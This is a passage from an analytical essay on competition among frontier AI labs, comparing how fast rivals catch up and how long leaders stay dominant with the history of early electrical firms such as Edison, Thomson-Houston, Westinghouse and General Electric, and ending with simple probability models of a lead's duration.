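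OpenAI lost market share even though few customers switched suppliers, because so much of the spending was new. Menlo estimates that businesses' spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. If total spending in a market doubles, a supplier that started with 24 percent can reach 40 percent by winning 56 percent of the new spending, even if no customer leaves a competitor. Switching costs will protect the leaders more once growth slows and most customers have chosen a supplier.

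It is also unclear how strong switching costs are in programming, Anthropic's best market. On OpenRouter, a frontier model's share of programming work halved in about nine weeks, faster than in any other use. Its share took about seven months to halve in role-play and showed no measurable decline in translation. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes said Anthropic still had to achieve deep integration with customers.

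Sacra reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900 percent, which means that customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. This increase shows that they liked the product, but not that they would find it hard to leave.

Reputation could also help the leading labs keep their customers, because a bank or hospital cannot easily check whether a model is secure and reliable and may pay more for a supplier it trusts. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models of similar measured ability, yet accounted for less than 30 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter in 2025. Trust may be part of the reason. Another reason is that the closed models were probably better than the comparison suggested, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones.

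OpenAI's reputation did not keep it in first place, even though ChatGPT made this kind of AI famous. Reputation seems to protect the established labs from cheap competitors more than from one another.

### Customer data and existing products

A lab with many users can learn from their questions and corrections, improve its model and attract still more users. This feedback helped internet search engines, but Korinek and Vipra doubt that it is as strong for language models, because user data is not the main source of improvement and one person gains little when someone else joins ChatGPT. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that data can help a follower more than the leader if each additional piece adds much less than the one before.

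The market shares support the same conclusion. OpenAI had far more users than Anthropic in 2023, but Anthropic still overtook it among businesses. Data that other companies cannot get may be more valuable. Google has YouTube, and xAI has posts from X, while many news sites now block the programs that labs use to collect text.

A company with existing products can offer AI to its current customers without spending money to find new ones. Google has put its models into Gmail and Google Docs, and Microsoft has put OpenAI's into Office. Microsoft had 30 percent of the market at the end of 2023 using another company's models, which shows how valuable existing products can be. Google had similar advantages at the time but only 7 percent. Google's share among businesses tripled by 2025, but its models had also improved a lot, so its existing products may explain only part of the increase.

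Kshirsagar adds that a cloud company can see which of its customers' AI products are successful and then launch its own version. This threatens businesses that build on the models more than it threatens rival labs. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj think control of such complementary assets is likely to produce a concentrated market. The shares since 2023 fit that prediction for the leading companies as a group, but are little help in predicting which of them will lead.

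### Where competition policy could matter

Competition authorities have paid attention to AI since the market was small. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with its backers, Amazon and Google. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t* (2026) argued that nobody had yet shown lasting market power or harm to competition. The center is generally skeptical of antitrust enforcement, but the frequent changes of leader support its view of the market for models, though not of the market for AI chips.

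Rules that make switching easier would probably change little, at least for developers who can already change models by editing one line of text. Merger rules could matter more. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and paid $650 million for a license, which gave it much of what a takeover would have. If a leading lab could no longer meet its commitments, authorities would have to decide whether to let a competitor absorb it in the same way.

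A ruling on contracts for computing power could also affect who dominates. Korinek and Vipra warn that a cloud company with an exclusive contract could use it to weaken a lab that competes with its own models. Google sells computing power to Anthropic and competes with it through Gemini, and reportedly owns about 14 percent of the company. Requiring cloud companies to serve competing labs on equal terms would protect Anthropic from one of its suppliers, but forcing Google to sell its stake could remove a reason for it to keep supplying Anthropic.

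## Does the electrical record apply to AI labs?

In the eight cases below, rivals took a median of just over a year to match an electrical leader, and never more than about four years. The companies that later dominated the industry were often not the ones that had led.

| Technology | Leader | Rival that caught up | Interval | What ended the lead | Who dominated later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
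| Dynamos | Gramme, about 1871 | Siemens, 1872 or 1873 | 1–2 years | A better winding | Siemens and AEG in Germany; General Electric and Westinghouse in the United States |
| Arc lighting | Brush, 1878 or 1879 | Thomson, end of 1881 | 2–4 years | A competing system with automatic regulation | Thomson-Houston, then General Electric |
| Incandescent lamps | Edison, May 1880 | Maxim, autumn 1880 | About 5 months | Imitation, perhaps with help from a former Edison employee | Edison's companies, then General Electric |
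| Complete incandescent systems | Edison, September 1882 | Thomson-Houston, 1885 | Almost 3 years | Thomson's own system | General Electric |
| Supply through transformers | Gaulard and Gibbs, 1884 | Ganz, August 1884 | Less than a year | Transformers connected in parallel | Westinghouse and General Electric in the United States |
| Practical transformer systems | Ganz, August 1884 | Westinghouse, March 1886 | 19 months | Purchased rights and Stanley's redesign | The same two |
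| Alternating-current sales in the United States | Westinghouse, November 1886 | Thomson-Houston, May 1887 | 6 months | Thomson's own designs | The same two |
| Polyphase transmission | AEG and Oerlikon, 1891 | Westinghouse, 1892 | About 1 year | Renewed work after the Frankfurt exhibition | The same two |

The interval for complete incandescent systems may be too long, because a smaller company could have matched Edison's before Thomson-Houston did.

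A forecast for AI based on this history has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Technical leads in early electrification were short.
2. Lasting dominance came later, and from assets other than a technical lead.
3. AI resembles electrification in the respects that produced both results.
4. Technical leads in AI will therefore probably be short, and a few firms may dominate for a long time.

### Why eight short leads are weak evidence

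Suppose that a share p of all technical leads last longer than four years. If the cases are independent, the chance that none of eight leads lasts that long is

(1 − p)^8

If three leads in ten lasted longer than four years, the chance of finding none that long among eight independent cases would be about 6 percent, so the table can't quite rule out that rate. The cases are also not really independent. Thomson's company or Westinghouse was the follower in five of the eight, so the short leads may partly reflect two companies that were unusually good at catching up.

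All eight cases also come from one industry. If 40 percent of inventions go more than four years without being duplicated, as Edwin Mansfield's figures suggest, the chance that all eight would be duplicated within four years is only about 2 percent. Either electrical equipment was easier to copy than most inventions, or the table leaves out the slow cases.

Famous firms are overrepresented, which could bias the result in either direction. Historians have written much more about Brush, Edison and Westinghouse than about most of the nearly fifty companies that made arc lights in the mid-1880s. If one of those companies matched Brush in 1880, his lead was shorter than the table shows. But the table would also omit any lead that nobody closed, which would make leads look shorter than they were. The dates are uncertain too, and Brush's lead could have been two years or four.

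Rivals clearly copied a lot of electrical equipment within a few years, but an exact average from this table would not be worth much.

### Where lasting dominance came from

Brush Electric led in both technology and sales but lost its lead. Case Western Reserve University's *Brush Electric Co* puts its early share of American arc-lighting equipment at 80 percent, about the same as Edison's share of incandescent lamps in 1886. The article attributes the company's decline in the mid-1880s to its failure to expand or to build a large research facility. The failure to expand is the better explanation, because Thomson-Houston overtook Brush without making major improvements to its own arc system after 1883.

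Some people called Thomson-Houston the "cowbird of the electrical industry," after a bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Wise considers this a legitimate strategy, now called fast following, and writes that General Electric used it successfully throughout its history.

Wise also disputes the usual explanations for the merger that created General Electric in 1892. The company later said that its two predecessors had complementary products, and its patent lawyer said the real reason was patents. Wise replies that each company was already moving into the other's products, that they could have shared patents without merging, and that each was large enough to produce efficiently on its own. He concludes that the financiers wanted to stop price competition. Two company reports support him. Edison General Electric blamed competition and falling prices for its lower profits in 1891, and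 General Electric's first annual report did not mention alternating current, supposedly one of Thomson-Houston's main contributions.

If Wise is right, General Electric's dominance began with a merger between two of three roughly equal competitors. AI could resemble electrification in every technical respect and still develop differently if competition authorities blocked a similar merger.

The tungsten lamp is the main exception to the claim that dominance came from assets other than technology. Rogers considers the tungsten patents more important to General Electric's dominance than Edison's patents. But General Electric was already large, which allowed it to buy the basic tungsten patent. The second premise therefore needs a small correction, because technology mattered to lasting dominance even though a company did not have to be the first to invent it.

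### How AI labs differ from electrical firms

The comparison between the two industries is the weakest part of the argument because they differ in at least seven ways that affect the forecast.

| | Electrical firms | AI labs | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of copying | About a year | Usually three to eight months for open-weight models | Shorter leads |
| Protection | Patents | Mostly secrecy | Less control over competitors |
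| Product | Machines and lamps | Software | Faster changes of leader, but established firms adapt more easily |
| Capital | Little for lamps, a lot for power networks | Billions of dollars a year | Fewer competitors |
| Customer lock-in | Wiring, meters and sockets | Weak for developers, stronger for large businesses | Faster changes of leader |
| Government | Tariffs, patent courts and antitrust | Export controls, safety testing and antitrust | Unclear |
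| Self-improvement | Almost none | AI helps with AI research | Possibly much longer leads |

A lead of a few months is worth more to an AI lab than it was to a lamp maker. AI labs copy one another faster than lamp makers did, but their products also become obsolete sooner. Edison's five-month lead was very short compared with the life of his design, since carbon filaments improved little between 1884 and the early 1900s. A frontier model typically loses half its revenue share within about 12 weeks, so a follower four months behind misses much of the period when that level of performance is most valuable.

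Secrecy gives a lab less power over competitors than a patent gave General Electric. The company used its tungsten patent to set other lamp makers' prices and quotas, even if they had worked out how to make the lamp themselves. A lab with a secret training method cannot stop or charge a competitor that discovers the same method independently. However, unlike a patent, a secret has no expiry date and can last until someone leaks or rediscovers it.

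Software makes it easier for challengers to reach customers and for established companies to change their methods. Thomson-Houston had to build machines and send engineers to install them, whereas an AI lab can offer a better model to every customer on the day it comes out. Edison's company had an option on the patents for the Ganz transformer, and one of its engineers, Frank Sprague, recommended alternating current in a confidential report in 1886, but the company stayed with direct current, partly to protect its existing stations. An AI lab's customers don't need new wiring or meters when the lab changes how it trains a model, so a new technique is less likely to ruin an established lab.

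High capital costs make the AI industry more concentrated than lamp making was in the 1880s, when a few thousand dollars was enough to start a factory. City Journal estimates that spending on power and grid infrastructure around 1920 was three times today's AI spending as a share of GDP. But hundreds of local power companies shared that cost, while a few labs and cloud companies pay for most of the computing power behind frontier AI. City Journal rejects the comparison between AI and the power grid, because the grid produces energy and AI uses it, and prefers a comparison with the invention of electric light. That objection has little effect on this comparison, since half of the cases in the table are about lamps, lighting systems or the dynamos that ran them.

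Financial trouble could also remove a leader whose technology is still good. According to Wise, General Electric had about $10 million in debts and only $1.3 million in cash in 1893, because Thomson-Houston had guaranteed bonds that its customers could no longer pay. J. P. Morgan's syndicate advanced the money in return for bonds later worth three times as much. Wise thinks a small company would have gone bankrupt. Anthropic faces the opposite risk, of being unable to pay its own suppliers, but it too would depend on patient investors.

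Lamp customers were less locked in to one manufacturer than you might expect from the equipment they used. American manufacturers used at least fourteen incompatible lamp bases in the early 1890s. By 1900, about 70 percent of the bases in use were Edison's and another 10 percent were Thomson-Houston's. General Electric had inherited both designs, yet it sold only about half of the country's lamps, because other companies made lamps that fitted the same sockets and customers could switch sellers without replacing them. Software developers who can easily switch between labs' models are in a similar position.

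Governments have helped some companies and restrained others in both industries. In 1892 General Electric's lawyers told New York officials that the company would incorporate in New Jersey unless it got better terms. New York passed a special law cutting its tax on the company's capital from 0.125% to 0.05%. Tariffs also protected American manufacturers, and chip export controls now limit Chinese labs. Governments worry about AI as a security risk, but they hardly saw electric lamps that way. They could protect a leading AI lab, hold it back or break it up, so this difference makes the forecast less certain but doesn't clearly change its direction.

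The forecast of short leads could be wrong if AI systems improve themselves. In the lamp business, the nearest equivalent was General Electric using its profits to fund a laboratory, which took about a decade to produce drawn tungsten wire. Early electrification was not a test of whether feedback from research could outpace the spread of knowledge to rivals, so its short leads are not evidence against a compounding lead in AI.

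### Nye's comparison with digital companies

*Comparing the Electrical and Digital Revolutions* (2025), a post by the historian David Nye on the blog After the American Century, divides the electrical industry into three layers. General Electric and Westinghouse made the equipment. Local utilities bought it and sold electricity, usually with no competitor in their town. Many small companies made products that plugged into the network. Today's digital companies are more vertically integrated, and each tries to offer a complete set of products and services. Consumers can switch companies but cannot easily combine different companies' systems.

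Nye writes about companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft rather than AI labs, but his layers help show where the labs would fit. A lab designs a model, much as General Electric designed a generator, and also runs it for customers, as a utility ran a central station. An open-weight model is more like an isolated plant, because the customer runs it. Utilities kept their local monopolies because a second set of wires seemed wasteful. AI labs lack this protection because customers can reach all of them through the same internet connection.

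Several other differences Nye describes favor today's leading companies. State boards oversaw the price of electricity, while digital companies have faced little regulation. A utility knew how much power a household used but not which appliances it bought, whereas digital companies keep detailed records of their customers. The difference in regulation is smaller for AI labs than it appears, because the state boards regulated utilities, not General Electric. Having customer data did not stop OpenAI from losing first place among businesses.

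Nye also stresses that electrification was slower. It took more than fifty years and reached one market after another, while digital technology is entering almost every part of the economy at once. Governments may therefore respond to a dominant AI company only after its position is well established. Such positions can last a long time. According to Nye, General Electric was still one of the five largest American companies in 1990, although lamps were by then only one of its many businesses.

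### Whether Ding's argument about countries applies to firms

In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Stanford, argues instead that a country gains more economic power by spreading a general-purpose technology (one with uses in many industries) than by inventing it first. For electricity, that would mean training many ordinary electrical engineers instead of concentrating on the best experts.

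Ding's main example for 1870 to 1914 is machine tools. Britain, France and Germany were more advanced scientifically, but the United States used the tools in more industries. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, and Germany trained many but taught them theory with little connection to industry. The number of American universities grew from fewer than 20 to more than 100 within a few decades, and many trained engineers.

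Electric lighting fits the pattern. Britain had Faraday, Swan and Carl Wilhelm Siemens, but by one count it had only 25 central stations in 1889, while the United States had almost 2,000 in 1891. However, Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared the use of electricity in manufacturing in five countries and found no general productivity bonus. Their result counts against the idea that spreading a technology is enough to bring economic benefits, but it doesn't support inventing first either.

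Ding's argument does not apply directly to firms. A country gains when its factories use electricity, whoever made the generators, but a manufacturer gains only from what it sells, and a technology often spreads because customers can buy it from someone else. If an AI lab's methods spread quickly, the lab could lose its lead while its country benefits.

The spread of a technology can still indirectly affect which companies succeed, in two ways. Slow adoption at home can hurt a country's manufacturers. British makers of electrical equipment developed slowly and could not keep foreign competitors out in the late 1890s, and many writers have blamed the country's weak power industry. A company can also win by being the best at spreading a technology, as Thomson-Houston did when its salesmen organized lighting companies in small towns.

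The time rivals have to overtake the current leaders also depends on how quickly customers adopt AI. Ding thought AI's effect on national productivity might take four decades to appear, and the IMF (2025) also expects its full economic impact to take time. If so, most future customers have not yet chosen a supplier, and today's market shares are a poor guide to the final ones. But Ding gave his estimate before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic's revenue has since grown about twelvefold in one year, so rivals may have much less time.

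### The chance of staying in first place

Let h be the chance that the company in first place loses it within a year. If h stays the same, the chance of holding first place for n years without a break is

(1 − h)^n

At h = 0.3, the chance of holding it for five years is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. The answer changes a great deal with h:

| Chance of losing first place each year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
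|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 30% at first, halving every year | 70% | 55% | 52% | 51% |

The right value of h depends on how first place is defined. On Epoch AI's capability index, the leader changed four times in 42 weeks, or about five times a year. At that rate, a company would have less than a 1 percent chance of staying first for a year. Some of those changes were smaller than the margin of error, but even one real change a year would make h about 63 percent.

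First place in sales seems to last longer. OpenAI led in business spending on language models in 2023, and Anthropic led in 2025. One change in about three years suggests an h of roughly 0.3, but a single event is very little evidence, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 percent to 84 percent a year.

The formula also counts only unbroken leads. OpenAI lost first place on Epoch's index twice during those 42 weeks and regained it both times. If three labs remained equally strong, each would have a one-in-three chance of being first on any distant date. The lead can therefore stay within the same small group while passing from one lab to another. If an outsider had a 5 percent chance each year of taking first place from the group, the probability that one of the current three would still lead after five years would be 0.95^5, or about 77 percent.

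A constant h fits General Electric badly. The company was the largest American lamp maker from 1892 to 1941, and at h = 0.3 the chance of such a long run would have been about one in 40 million. Its real h must have been much lower, because it had bought or made agreements with most of its competitors. Someone who estimated h in 1891 from the previous decade's turnover could not have predicted how long the next leader would last.

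The formula also fails if leads compound, because each year in first place then lowers the chance of losing it the next year. In the last row of the table, h starts at 0.3 and halves every year, so the leader's chance of staying first levels off at about 51 percent instead of falling toward zero.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that leads compound in this way and an 80 percent chance that h stays at 0.3. The chance of an unbroken lead is then

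0.2 × 0.52 + 0.8 × 0.17 ≈ 24 percent after five years

0.2 × 0.51 + 0.8 × 0.03 ≈ 12 percent after ten years

The compounding case accounts for less than half of the five-year figure but more than four-fifths of the ten-year one. A long-range forecast therefore depends mainly on how likely leads are to compound, and the electrical record is not enough to determine that.
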